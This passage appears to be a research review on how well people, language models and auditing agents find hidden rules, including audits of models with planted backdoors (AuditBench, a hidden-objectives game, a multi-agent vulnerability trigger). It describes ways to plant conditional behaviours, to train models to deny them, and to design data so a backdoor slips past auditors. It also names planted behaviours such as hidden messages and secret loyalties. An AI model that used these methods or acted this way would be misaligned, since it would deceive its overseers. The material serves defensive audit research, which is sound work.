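| Adults | 34 of 51 | 48 of 51 |
| GPT-5 | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| GPT-5 mini | 15 of 24 | 23 of 24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 of 24 | 19 of 24 |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 8 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| o4-mini | 6 of 24 | 18 of 24 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 1 of 24 | 11 of 24 |

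All but GPT-5 did much worse when the machine needed both objects (a conjunction). GPT-5 beat the average adult on both rules. Samiei and colleagues say that even strong models generally remain below the top human performers on conjunctions, but they define top performers as people who got everything right, so no model could have beaten them. Each model's 24 attempts covered only six different arrangements, each repeated four times.

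The both-objects rule and the either-object rule have the same number of literals but different firing rates. If objects 1 and 2 are the relevant ones, the machine switches on for 4 of the 16 combinations when both are required and for 12 when either is enough. The order of testing also matters, and people tended to start with single objects. Testing each of the four objects alone identifies an either-object rule, because the machine switches on for exactly two of them. Under a both-objects rule, the machine stays off in all four tests.

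The conjunction becomes easy to find when the search starts with all four objects, as it does for an auditor who starts with every candidate feature present. The machine switches on with all four, and removing the objects one at a time switches it off twice, once for each object that matters. If the only possible rules are "all of these" and "any of these", five tests are enough to identify the conjunction. Adults who solved it used 11 tests on average, and GPT-5 used 10.

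Choosing the tests also helped people understand the results. Other adults watched a participant's tests and outcomes without choosing any tests. When the machine needed both objects, 45% of these observers named the right ones, compared with 69% of the people who had chosen the tests. A reviewer who only reads the log of someone else's audit may likewise understand the results less well than the auditor.

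Jhaveri and colleagues used a similar machine with four or eight objects and added a rule under which exactly one of the relevant objects must be present. The best reasoning model without special instructions, QwQ-32B, solved 80% of 192 games. Four objects have only 16 combinations, though, so a model could have tried them all within its 45 tests. *HERO'S JOURNEY* (2026), a set of text games with hidden rules, allows only about as many attempts as an exhaustive search would need. A model that has worked out the rule should finish well within that limit.

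### Rule complexity in a card game

In *Can LLMs Play the Game of Science?*, Louapre (2026) tested 12 models on rules that differ much more in complexity. In his version of the card game Eleusis, a model plays one card at a time from a hand of 12 and learns whether a secret rule accepts it. The model states its current guess and its confidence on every turn, and has 30 turns to submit a correct rule.

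Louapre wrote 26 rules, and every model played each one three times. He measured each rule's complexity by combining the number of branches in the code that implements it with the length of that code. The correlation between complexity and success was −0.67. This somewhat overstates how well the measure predicts success, because Louapre chose the weight given to length to make the correlation as strong as possible.

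| | Simplest quarter of rules | Second quarter | Third quarter | Most complex quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.2, high reasoning | 100% | 100% | 100% | 81% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 96% | 93% | 94% | 52% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79% | 73% | 67% | 10% |
| Average of all 12 models | 93% | 78% | 80% | 36% |

The two stronger models' success rates hardly changed with complexity until the top quarter, where they fell sharply. Testing an audit only on rules with one or two conditions could overstate how well such a model would handle longer rules.

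Many of the hardest rules also differ in kind from the others, because they depend on earlier cards as well as the current one. Models found one such rule, "go up in rank after a red card and down after a black one", only 14% of the time. Two rules about single cards make a cleaner comparison. Models found "only black face cards" in 75% of games and "face cards must be red and number cards must be black" in 31%. The second rule is the negation of exclusive-or and needs four literals, while the first needs two. The second was harder even though it accepts half the deck and the first accepts only 6 of 52 cards, so the difficulty can't be due to how few cards the rule accepts.

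One rule can be easier to find than another that is equally complex. Models scored 25 points on average for "only spades" and 20 for "no spades", where a higher score means finding the rule sooner with fewer wrong guesses. Feldman's volunteers also did better when fewer cases were positive. Rules based on familiar ideas are easier to find too. Louapre notes that "only face cards" is easier than "only aces, twos and threes", although their code is equally complex.

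Louapre had another model translate each guess into code, then checked whether the code accepted and rejected the same cards as the true rule in 100 simulated continuations of the game. This tests what a rule does rather than how it is worded, which is close to what identifying a rule in an audit requires. By this standard, GPT 5.2 eventually found the rule in 95% of games. GPT-4 scored 44% on Loo and colleagues' propositional rules, but the two tasks differ too much for a direct comparison.

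The models were much worse at estimating whether their guesses were right. When they reported 80% confidence, their guesses were often correct only about 20% of the time. GPT 5.2 was the best calibrated. It submitted about one wrong rule in every four games, and typically kept testing for three or four turns after it had found the right one. Those extra turns lowered its score, but an auditor would usually be glad to run a few extra tests on a rule before reporting it.

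Some models also made their guesses too complicated. Claude Haiku 4.5 once guessed the correct rule, that ranks repeat in pairs, but added limits on the suits and on how often each rank could appear. Half of GPT-OSS-120B's confident guesses were at least 1.3 times as complex as the true rule, although most models' guesses were close to the right complexity. People in the laboratory more often guessed rules that were too simple. Extra conditions make a guess too narrow, and positive tests can never reveal that error.

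### Models from the second half of 2026

Newer models have caught up with people in some hidden-rule games. For *Learn2Play Bench*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) wrote 20 text games with unfamiliar rules, including one in which stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion and hard work does not. Players had five or ten attempts at each game. Across all attempts, Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 61 points out of 100 and GPT-6 Astra averaged 56, compared with 54 for the person whose best attempts scored highest. But that person's best attempts averaged 84, compared with 80 for Opus 5.5 and 76 for Astra.

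These scores depend on both finding a rule and using it well. In one game, an agent learned which rooms were safe for hotel guests but did not plan ahead, and left a later guest with nowhere to stay. *DiG-bench* (2026) separates the two skills by giving Gemini 3.1 Pro a description of the rules and running the same games again. The results suggest that finding the rules was a main source of difficulty. *Witness* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about models such as Claude Opus 5, but reports that smaller models had trouble both finding and applying rules. The best of 18 models solved only 24% of the paper's private test puzzles.

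Li and colleagues also found that summarising results too early can be risky. After one combination of ingredients failed in a gem-making game, an agent running on Claude Opus 5 added a rule to its own instructions to avoid many other combinations, including one that would have worked. Kimi K3 did better with the complete record of earlier attempts than with any of the methods that condensed it, but Opus 5 reached higher peak scores with two of those methods than with the full record. An auditing agent should at least keep its raw test results, so it can return to them if a conclusion turns out to be wrong.

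How much an auditor reasons can matter as much as which model it is. In *SciResearch-Eval* (2026), which tests how well agents design and interpret experiments, the Claude 5.5 models did much better when they reasoned for longer, at considerable cost. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and some other models did not improve, and Qwen3.8 reasoned at length but still did poorly. If a model on a low reasoning setting fails to find a hidden rule, that is therefore weak evidence that there is none.

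None of these four benchmarks varies the logical length of a rule while holding the rest of the task constant, so they can't show whether the newest models still have the sharp drop in performance that Louapre found for his most complex rules.

Rare conditions remain a problem for language models. *Asking the right question is key to AI discovery* (2026) tested whether Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1-Sol could work out an unknown equation by choosing what to measure. The equation was smooth except for a peak in one narrow region. After six rounds, both agents had measured inside that region significantly less often than random sampling would have. Neither found the peak without measuring there. Once they had a strong reading from the peak, they could work out its shape if enough rounds remained.

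An equation with a narrow peak resembles a model that behaves normally except under a rare condition. The agents were good at working out the details after the first hit, but worse than chance at getting one. An audit that relies on a language model to choose every test could have the same weakness. Choosing some of the tests at random, or by going systematically through the features on the checklist, would guard against it.

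## Training experiments on which rules neural networks actually learn

The hidden rule in a game like Eleusis is the one the experimenter wrote down, but a trained model's rule is whatever the network learned from its examples, which may not be what the trainers intended. Neural networks tend to fit data with simple functions, a tendency called *simplicity bias*. If this bias is strong enough, a network trained on a complex rule may learn a simpler one, or none at all, and auditors would rarely face the hardest rules.

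### Simplicity as sensitivity

Much of this research measures simplicity by *sensitivity* instead of formula length. To calculate it, take an input, flip each feature in turn and count the flips that change the output. A function's average sensitivity is the average of that count over all inputs:

s(f) = Σ P(flipping feature i changes the output)

When all combinations of three features are equally likely, flipping one feature changes their conjunction a quarter of the time and their parity every time. The conjunction's sensitivity is therefore 3 × ¼ = 0.75, and parity's is 3.

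| Rule | Literals | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Conjunction of ten features | 10 | 0.02 |
| Conjunction of three features | 3 | 0.75 |
| One feature (Type I) | 1 | 1 |
| Type III | 4 | 1.5 |
| Type IV | 5 | 1.5 |
| Exclusive-or (Type II) | 4 | 2 |
| Type V | 6 | 2 |
| Parity of three features (Type VI) | 10 | 3 |

Apart from ties, sensitivity ranks the six types in the order Nosofsky and Palmeri found when students learned categories of colours. Adding a condition to a conjunction raises its literal count but lowers its sensitivity, because the rule fires less often and gets closer to "never", which has a sensitivity of zero. A bias towards low sensitivity therefore doesn't disfavour long conjunctions, although it might lead a network to learn "never" instead.

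Sensitivity is easiest to interpret for rules over a few yes-or-no features. *Noise Stability of Transformer Models* (2026) argues that sensitivity is a poor measure of simplicity in real language models, where every token (a word or part of one) has some influence on the output.

### Early work on simplicity bias

Networks favour simple functions even before training. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, gave ten billion small networks random weights and recorded which function each one computed. Some functions came up many times, and the frequent ones were all simple. The networks had seven yes-or-no inputs, which allow 2^128 possible functions, so if all functions were equally likely, almost certainly none would have appeared twice. When trained, such networks made more errors on new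 inputs if the target function was complex.

*Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues, 2022) studied transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. Random transformers computed less sensitive functions than random LSTMs, an older design that reads its input one item at a time. Sensitivity rose during training in both designs.

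Despite the bias, transformers learned rules that depend on only a few inputs. When three of 50 inputs mattered, they learned every possible rule, including parity, even with 10% of the training labels wrong. They also learned the parity of four out of 40 inputs from as few as 2,500 examples. They failed when five of 100 inputs mattered and when the rule was the parity of all 40 inputs.

Hahn and Rofin explain the failure on long parities in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (2024). A transformer can compute a long parity in principle, but even a tiny change to its weights usually makes the function much less sensitive, so training is unlikely to find weights that compute the parity. Their theorem describes what happens as inputs become very long, and it doesn't apply to a parity over a fixed handful of features.

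The difficulty also disappears if the transformer can write down intermediate steps. It can then update a running answer one input at a time, and each update depends only on the current answer and the next input. A model that reasons in writing before it answers could therefore follow a rule that it could not learn to compute without those steps.

The strength of the simplicity bias depends on the network's design and training. Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, attribute the bias to a common choice of activation function, the operation each unit applies to its input. They found replacements that favour more complex functions and work better on some tasks. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) describes related work in which random networks lost some of their bias in a "chaotic" regime.

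Training can also bias which rules a network learns. When Marinescu and colleagues gave a standard network the nine labelled objects from the classic 1978 task, it produced the same answer for all 16 objects. They then trained a network on 10,000 concepts, most with short formulas, before giving it the task. This network's answers closely matched people's (R² = 0.95), and the six types had roughly the same order of difficulty for it as for people. A language model's earlier training may likewise affect which hidden rules it learns easily.

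### People and networks start from the same simple rule

Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *From simple to complex*, compared how people and small networks with 20 hidden units learned the same rules. They asked 87 online volunteers to sort cartoon bees into good and bad. The bees differed in wing length, body pattern and number of legs, and volunteers saw all eight kinds 48 times with feedback. In every rule, one feature alone predicted the answer better than chance but not perfectly.

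People and networks both learned to classify the bees that fitted a one-feature rule sooner than the exceptions. The researchers also estimated which rule each person was using on each trial. The rule's sensitivity rose with practice, as it did in the networks.

The early rule still mattered after people had learned the full one. In a final test, each bee had one feature hidden. Among 20 people who had mastered a rule that any of three single features approximated equally well, those who had relied more on a feature while learning also relied on it more in the test. If language models behave similarly, a model that has fully learned a hidden rule might fall back on part of it when a conversation leaves some features unclear.

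Rubruck and colleagues left out parity and exclusive-or, for which no rule based on a single feature does better than chance. The evidence for a shared path therefore covers only rules with a useful simple approximation that learners can pick up first.

### When training moves beyond the simple rule

A network has a reason to learn the exceptions only if they matter enough in the training data. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat training as a search for the shortest description of the data:

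total cost = bits to describe the rule + N × extra bits per example to correct its errors

A simple rule takes few bits to describe, but the bits needed to correct its errors add up as the number of examples, N, grows, and eventually the complex rule takes fewer bits in total. Suppose the complex rule takes 40 more bits to describe than a simple one that gets 1% of examples wrong. Corrections then take about 0.08 bits per example, so the complex rule has the shorter total after about 500 examples. If the simple rule is wrong only once in 10,000 examples, the switch comes after about 27,000. By then the data would contain only about three exceptions, so an ideal learner needs a lot of data but few examples of the rare case.

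Marty and colleagues tested the theory on images of digits in which a colour and a watermark also gave clues to the answer. As the amount of data grew, the networks went from using simple clues to using complex ones, in the order the theory predicted.

However, real networks can fail to learn a parity in the training steps available. In *Sometimes less is more*, Paren (2026) trained transformers and simpler networks on parities in which half the inputs mattered. With 8,000 examples and a fixed number of training steps, a transformer reliably learned a parity of eight features among 16. When every example was new, it learned parities of at most five features among ten in the same number of steps. When larger datasets were given more steps, the limit rose to ten features among 20, with 240,000 examples.

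Easy clues made it harder for networks to learn a parity. Paren gave networks five clues that were each right 60% of the time, along with a parity that was always right. With 8,000 examples, both kinds of network fitted the training data almost perfectly but had trouble applying parities of five or more features to new inputs. They could apply longer parities only when the easy clues were very short.

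Errors in the features can also make a simpler rule fit better. In the running example, the feature for where the user works may be wrong because the conversation only hints at it. Suppose each feature in the training data is wrong with probability p, while the labels are right. An example that appears to meet all ten conditions of a conjunction actually meets them with probability (1 − p)^10. Once p exceeds about 7%, this probability is below one half, so the most accurate yes-or-no prediction is that the rule never fires. For a conjunction of three features, the threshold is about 21%. Parity has no such threshold below 50%, so the most accurate prediction can still follow a parity at error rates where it would ignore a long conjunction.

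Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Trapped by simplicity*, saw this pattern in transformers. Some transformers trained on inputs with errors learned a parity of four features among 20, but many attempts failed. Transformers also learned majority rules over an odd number of features. They generally failed on 3,200 randomly generated rules, despite near-optimal accuracy on new data with the same kind of errors. A developer who checked only that accuracy would think the model had learned the intended rule.

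### Contrasting examples

Whether a network learns a rule can depend as much on the examples where the rule does not apply as on those where it does. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that training data with little effect on its own can create a hidden rule when harmless data is added. In one experiment, the rule was to answer in German when a particular user name appeared. A model trained only on examples with that name never answered in German. After the researchers added similar examples that had other names or no name, and no link to German, the model answered in German in 72% of tests that used the name and in none of the others.

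They explain this with a simple regression model. If every example has both the same task and the same name, the data can't be used to determine which of the two goes with the behaviour, and the learner attributes it mostly to the task. Adding examples of the same task without the name makes it possible to distinguish their effects. An auditor who examines each batch of training data separately could therefore approve two batches that produce a hidden rule when combined.

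A model also needs contrasting examples to learn a rule that combines several conditions. If biased advice appears in the training data only in long conversations about regulation with AI-company employees, any one of those three features would explain the bias. Examples that meet all but one of the conditions and contain normal advice rule out explanations that use fewer conditions. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) used such near misses to train a seven-billion-parameter model to slant its answers only when a user both claimed to work for the federal government and asked for a policy position.

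### Do complex hidden rules limit themselves?

One optimistic argument from these results is that a rule complex enough to defeat an audit may also be too complex for training to produce. The argument is most convincing for rules that emerge by accident. Ordinary training data may contain few near misses, the examples that meet most but not all of a rule's conditions and would teach a model the precise combination. It also contains plenty of easier clues that the model can learn instead. The argument is weaker for rules planted on purpose, because whoever plants the rule can supply the near misses and remove the easier clues.

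The argument also requires the limit on what networks learn to be close to the limit on what auditors find, but the two are far apart in the small experiments. Parity of three features is the hardest of the six types for people, but transformers learned it among 50 inputs with one label in ten wrong. Paren's transformers learned parities of ten features. Long conjunctions are another problem for the argument. They are hard to detect because they fire very rarely, and they have very low sensitivity, so simplicity bias gives little protection against them if it works through sensitivity.

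A common reply to the optimistic argument is that larger models learn more complex functions, so whatever protection exists today will shrink. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* offers some support, reporting that across 24 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, the larger ones learned harmful behaviour from less exposure to it. But that experiment varied the amount of harmful data, and a model that needs fewer examples to learn a simple behaviour won't necessarily learn a more complicated condition.

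Other evidence suggests the opposite. *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) says that larger networks often show simplicity bias and may even increase it. Valle Pérez and colleagues expected the bias to change little with the number of parameters once a network can express nearly every function. In one of Paren's comparisons, a wider transformer with 30 times the data and twice the training steps did worse on parity, because the number of steps had not kept up with the data. Size alone therefore doesn't determine which rules a model will learn.

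A model that fails to learn the intended rule may not be easier to audit. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), Dubiński, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes that contained a poisonous ingredient only if the dish contained fish. Poisoned fish recipes made up 20% of the data. The model gave misaligned (harmful or malicious) answers 8.7% of the time when a user said they were bored on a fishing trip, but never when the user said they were bored on a road trip. It also gave misaligned answers 4.3% of the time when asked about making money in the maritime industry, but never when the same question didn't mention the industry.

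The condition in the training data was a single literal, that the dish contains fish. The condition the model learned also covers fishing trips, shipping and perhaps much else, with a different strength for each. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues used training prompts with an added instruction that made the bad behaviour seem acceptable. Instructions of a similar form, even those with the opposite meaning, later triggered misaligned answers. The coding model that Wang and Mannby trained also responded to multi-agent cues that were not in its training data.

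A looser condition fires on more inputs, so an auditor is more likely to find it by chance, but it is harder to state correctly. It also makes audits harder to score. If researchers grade reports against the rule they meant to plant, they may mark an auditor wrong for describing what the model does. To avoid this, they would have to test the model on near misses and related cues first, then grade the reports against the rule it learned.

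## Audits that question models with planted behaviours

Unlike a card game, which has a short list of legal moves, a language model accepts any text, and its answers vary and may include denials of its own behaviour. Several groups have planted behaviours in full language models and had people or AI agents look for them. None of these audits varied rule length while holding everything else constant, but they show that other factors affect an auditor's success strongly enough to hide an effect of complexity.

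### One objective behind 52 odd behaviours

For the contest in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, which they ran in 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic used 52 invented flaws in *reward models*, the AI models that score a chatbot's answers during its training. One supposed flaw was that reward models give high scores to recipes containing chocolate, even recipes for omelettes. The researchers trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on documents describing all 52 flaws, then trained it to exploit 47 of them. It also exploited the other five, so it had learned a more general objective, which was to do whatever it expected reward models to score highly. The researchers also trained it never to admit this. When Anthropic later replicated the model, exploitation again rose for both the flaws used in training and those held back.

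Four teams investigated the model without knowing any of this. After a period of open investigation, each team received one of the 52 behaviours and had to explain its cause and list everything else the model did for the same reason. The three teams that could search a sample of the model's training data gave the right explanation and identified the 52 behaviours. The fourth team, which could not search the data, failed the task.

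The decisive step was finding the few training documents about reward models. After that, a team could copy the flaws from the documents or ask the model what it knew about them. Anthropic warns against drawing strong conclusions from four teams' results, and notes that real training data may not contain a small set of documents that explains everything.

Written out as separate rules, this model's behaviour looks very complex, with 52 conditions and 52 responses, such as adding chocolate if the answer is a recipe. Someone who knows about the flaws can reduce it to one short rule: do what reward models supposedly like. An auditor who only chatted with the model could have catalogued thirty of the oddities correctly and still been unable to predict the thirty-first. The variety of strange things a model does is therefore a poor guide to how long its rule is. The teams needed both the short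 rule and the list of what reward models supposedly like, because the rule predicts nothing without the list.

The fastest team needed one researcher and 90 minutes. It used a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that breaks a network's activations into features that people can try to label, and looked for features linked to suspicious training text. Anthropic later found that searching the training data by meaning, with the same prompt, worked just as well. The autoencoder was more useful when the auditor started from a symptom, such as the chocolate omelette recipe. Searching for similar text returned only more recipes, but the features active while the model wrote the recipe included some about reward-model flaws. Switching these features on and off showed that they caused the model to add chocolate.

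AI agents have since played the same game. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, a 2025 post by Anthropic researchers, reports that an agent solved it in 13% of runs, and that pooling the findings of many runs raised the success rate to 42%. Winning again depended on tools for reading the model's internals and searching its training data.

### How AuditBench works

One game can't show which behaviours are easier to find than others. For AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight language model, and made four versions of each, which gives 56 models. The versions differ in two ways:

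- **How the model learned the behaviour.** Half the models trained on 40,000 documents describing it. The other half trained on 3,000 conversations demonstrating it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones.
- **How the model learned to keep it secret.** In the milder method, the model trained on answers from which the researchers had removed any confession. The stronger method, called KTO, also used real confessions as examples of what not to write.

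The investigator was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could set the model's instructions and chat with it over several turns. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to submit up to ten guesses, and another model judged whether any matched the planted behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues ran the investigator 16 times on each model with each set of tools, for a total of 896 runs per set.

The investigator had instructions to compare each suspected trigger with close alternatives and report the narrowest condition its evidence supported. This is close to identification, but allowing ten guesses makes the test much easier. A report with one correct condition and nine wrong ones counts as a success, even though a reader wouldn't know which to believe.

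Three of the added tools change how the investigator gets text from the model. *Prefilling* means writing the first words of the model's answer, *user sampling* means having the model write the user's next message, and *text completion* means having it continue a plain document. In the assisted versions, a second AI model writes 20 or 100 varied prompts at a time and the investigator reads the results.

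| Tool added to basic chat | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, user sampling or text completion, unassisted | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Assisted prefilling | 51.6% |
| Assisted user sampling | 53.2% |
| Assisted text completion | 58.0% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Adjusting the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three techniques helped only when something other than the investigator generated the prompts. In two thirds of the runs that offered unassisted text completion, the investigator never used it. Language models also chose their tests badly in Wason's number task, but the effect of poor choices is easier to measure in these audits, because the same techniques with better prompts raised success by 17 to 23 percentage points.

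### Training method and internal access

Averaged over all the tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the models that learned from documents and had the milder secrecy training, and in 22.2% of runs on the models that learned from conversations and had the stronger secrecy training. Both groups have the same 14 behaviours with the same stated conditions, so the training method alone accounts for the 29-point difference. A researcher who compared a simple rule planted with documents to a complex one planted with conversations could easily mistake the effect of training for an effect of complexity.

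One likely reason is that the documents described the behaviour to the models in words. Before any secrecy training, the document-trained models often confessed when asked, while most of the conversation-trained models did not reliably confess. Assisted text completion, which prompts a model to write more documents, found the behaviour in 86.6% of runs on document-trained models with milder secrecy training and 82.6% with the stronger kind. The hidden-objectives game has the same limitation. Its researchers think it plausible that training data openly discussing AI models with the planted objective helped all their techniques.

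Five of the tools read or changed the model's internal activations. Two were steering methods, which push activations in a chosen direction. The others were sparse autoencoders, the *logit lens*, which translates intermediate activations into predicted words, and *activation oracles*, which are language models trained to describe activations in plain English. On document-trained models with milder secrecy training, these tools raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made almost no difference on conversation-trained models with the same secrecy training, and they lowered success by nearly four percentage points on models with the stronger secrecy training. Even in the most favourable setting, the best tools that only questioned the model did better than these five.

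Sheshadri and colleagues attribute part of this to distraction. Models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they did not have, and the investigator followed up these false leads. In runs where the investigator read Petri's summaries, it questioned the model about a third as often as with basic chat. In half of those runs, it used its questions to test ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation.

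### The 14 behaviours by type of condition

The benchmark wasn't designed to compare rules. Its 14 behaviours were grouped by their conditions after the fact, and some could go in more than one group. Three have no condition: flattering the user, promoting itself and encouraging emotional attachment. Two depend on the history of the conversation, with the model getting steadily more peppy in one and more defensive about the dignity of inanimate objects in the other. The other nine depend on roughly one condition, such as a request for a reward function or a question about AI safety sources. The table gives the basic chat results for the behaviours that Sheshadri and colleagues discuss individually.

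| Behaviour | Condition | Result with basic chat |
|---|---|---|
| Flattery, Self Promotion, Emotional Bond | none | found reliably |
| Animal Welfare: withholds information | the user might harm animals | 60 of 64 runs |
| Defer-To-Users: agrees with errors | the user is wrong | 17 of 64 runs |
| Anti AI Regulation: expresses scepticism | the topic is specific legislation | 1 of 16 runs |
| Contextual Optimism: gives only praise | the user is an Anthropic researcher | rarely found |
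| Data Poisoning: hides messages in its output | the model takes the task to be generating synthetic data | often never seen |
| Secret Loyalty: favours Russia's interests | the topic is policy | often never seen |

The figure for Anti AI Regulation comes from one version of the model, trained with the easiest combination of methods, while the two counts out of 64 cover all four versions.

In AuditBench, behaviours without a condition were easier to find than most of those with one, as expected if complexity makes a rule harder to find. But among behaviours with a single condition, success ranged from 94% for Animal Welfare to 6% for Anti AI Regulation. That range is too wide for the number of conditions to be the main explanation. AuditBench also contains no rule as long as a conjunction of three features, and no exclusive-or or parity rules, so it provides no evidence about the kinds of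 rule that people and language models find hardest.

Some of these behaviours appear far more often than others. Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026), in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, collected the document-trained models' answers to a standard set of everyday requests and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 label the answers that showed the planted behaviour. The share ranged from over 80% for Flattery to about 0.01% for Contextual Optimism. At those rates, an auditor reading random answers would have a 96% chance of seeing Flattery within two answers, but would need to read about 30,000 for a 95% chance of seeing Contextual Optimism once. The unconditional behaviours are also the frequent ones, so frequency alone could explain why audits find them more often.

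Rarity doesn't explain the effect of training method, however. Prasanna and colleagues found that models with stronger secrecy training, though harder to audit, showed their behaviours more often on everyday requests than models with milder training, sometimes in bizarre ways. When asked whether a sentence supported or opposed a topic, one model addressed its answer to "@AnthropicSafetyStaff" and praised their approach to AI safety.

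Odd behaviour may also be easier to find. A model that lectures a restaurant reviewer about animal supply chains stands out, while a sceptical remark about an AI bill could be an ordinary opinion. To recognise the remark as part of a pattern, an auditor would have to compare the model's views on AI laws with its views on other laws.

Auditing with longer conversations gave mixed results. Petri holds conversations of up to 15 turns. With its summaries, the investigator found Defer-To-Users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17, but found Animal Welfare in only 37, down from 60. Increasing Pep depends on the history of a conversation, so it can only appear over several turns. Petri's summaries described the escalating enthusiasm directly, but investigators attributed it to sycophancy, a simpler trait that doesn't depend on history, and missed the behaviour.

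Some models may not have learned the stated rule at all. Sheshadri and colleagues confirmed that all 56 Llama models showed their planted behaviours more than the original model did. They also planted the behaviours in a smaller model, Qwen3-14B. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes a stricter check of 13 of the resulting models, which required each to misbehave on more than half of the prompts designed to trigger it, and clearly more often than the original Qwen model. Only seven passed. If an auditor finds nothing in one of the other six, the reason may be that the behaviour is weak, not that its condition is well hidden.

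### Contextual Optimism and the missing feature

The condition for Contextual Optimism is very simple. An auditor who suspected the condition could test for it with two messages, asking for comments on the same weak essay first as an Anthropic researcher and then as someone else. The investigator could claim any identity, but with basic chat it rarely found the behaviour.

With assisted user sampling, the investigator succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on the document-trained model and 14 of 16 on the conversation-trained model, both with milder secrecy training. Sheshadri and colleagues describe how these models, when writing the user's side of a conversation, invented users who introduced themselves as Anthropic researchers. The investigator then compared how the model treated users from different AI companies and noticed the favouritism. This worked even on the conversation-trained model, although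 its training had scored only the assistant's side of each conversation.

The rule was equally simple in the runs that failed and those that succeeded. In the successful runs, the tool put the user's employer on the investigator's list of things to test, and identifying the rule then took only a few comparisons. Rarity still mattered, because the invented messages also triggered the behaviour when the investigator sent them back to the model. In an open-ended search, rarity and vocabulary are hard to separate, since the auditor's tests will almost never contain a feature the auditor hasn't thought of.

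None of the tools that used the model's internals helped with Contextual Optimism. Three of them analysed activations from a fixed set of 50 prompts, most of which asked the model about its secrets and true goals. If no prompt in the set comes from an Anthropic researcher, the activations may contain no trace of the condition. An auditor who examines a model's internals may therefore also need to think of the right inputs.

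Internal access can supply a missing feature in other cases, such as Anti AI Regulation. On the document-trained model with milder secrecy training, basic chat found this behaviour in 1 run of 16. When the investigator had a sparse autoencoder, the tool listed features about AI governance and regulation, and the investigator then asked about AI policy and found the behaviour in 8 runs. The investigator found it in 14 runs with activation oracles, and in 15 with either assisted prefilling or assisted text completion. These results may somewhat overstate how well the tools work, because Sheshadri and colleagues had tuned them on this model, but not on Contextual Optimism.

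Knowing the subject of a hidden behaviour is sometimes not enough to find it. One model wrote code that gave the expected answers to a set of tests without solving the problem. The autoencoder pointed to competitive programming problems, but investigators asked generic questions about puzzles and code and did not check for this kind of cheating.

User sampling is also limited as a general remedy because it works only when training has left the model inclined to write about the people or situations that trigger the behaviour. On conversation-trained models with the stronger secrecy training, no tool beat basic chat by more than 2.1 points.

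### A condition made of many cues

Wang and Mannby trained a coding model to insert vulnerabilities in multi-agent settings. This condition is a single idea, but no single word or phrase signals it. The training prompts used nine kinds of cue, such as a task assigned by a coordinating agent, a workspace shared with other agents, or work handed over by another agent. The rule's complexity therefore depends on the vocabulary used to describe it. It has one literal if the vocabulary includes "multi-agent setting", but someone who can only list cues needs a disjunction of nine.

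To test whether the model had learned the idea, Wang and Mannby gave it five kinds of cue that were absent from its training, including messages from a queue and code changes written by bots. It inserted vulnerabilities in 97.6% of these cases. A second model, trained on only three kinds of cue, did so in 18.5%. Neither model did so when working alone. The first model also had a larger training set, which may explain part of the difference.

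An auditor who reported "the multi-agent setting" would describe the first model's rule accurately. The same report would be wrong about the second model in about four out of five cases with an unfamiliar cue, even though the researchers intended the same condition for both. The second model's actual rule is probably harder to state, since it covers some unfamiliar cues but not most.

The researchers also ruled out multi-agent vocabulary alone and a lack of human review as simpler explanations. The model inserted no vulnerabilities in 108 attempts with prompts that described a single agent but were full of multi-agent jargon. It inserted vulnerabilities in 105 of 108 multi-agent attempts even when told that a person would review the code, and it wrote secure code in all 108 single-agent attempts without review. Without these comparisons, an auditor might have mistaken either condition for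 the trigger.

The auditor that usually named the right condition for the first model had a sample of outputs from both settings. An auditor that ran only ordinary single-agent tests would have seen no vulnerabilities, however many it ran.

### False alarms in yes-or-no audits

Wang and Mannby's auditor flagged the clean model almost as often as the trained one. AuditBench can't show whether its investigator has the same problem, because every model in it has a planted behaviour and the investigator is told this in its instructions.

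*Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025) measures false alarms directly. An AI agent had to distinguish models fine-tuned for harmful purposes from models with harmless fine-tuning. The middle column of the table gives the share of harmful models the agent detected when the alarm threshold was set to flag 1% of harmless models. The last column gives the probability that the agent rates a random harmful model as more suspicious than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

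| What the auditor could use | Harmful models detected | Probability of ranking a pair correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Questions to the models | 1.4% | 0.563 |
| A benchmark | 19.4% | 0.761 |
| The training data | 23.1% | 0.849 |
| All the tools together | 56.2% | 0.811 |

The agent could hardly tell harmful models from harmless ones by questioning them, but reading the training data helped far more. This agrees with the hidden-objectives game, where the team without the training data lost. More tools did not always help. With no false alarms allowed, the agent detected 45.3% of harmful models using one smaller set of tools, compared with 6.2% using the full set.

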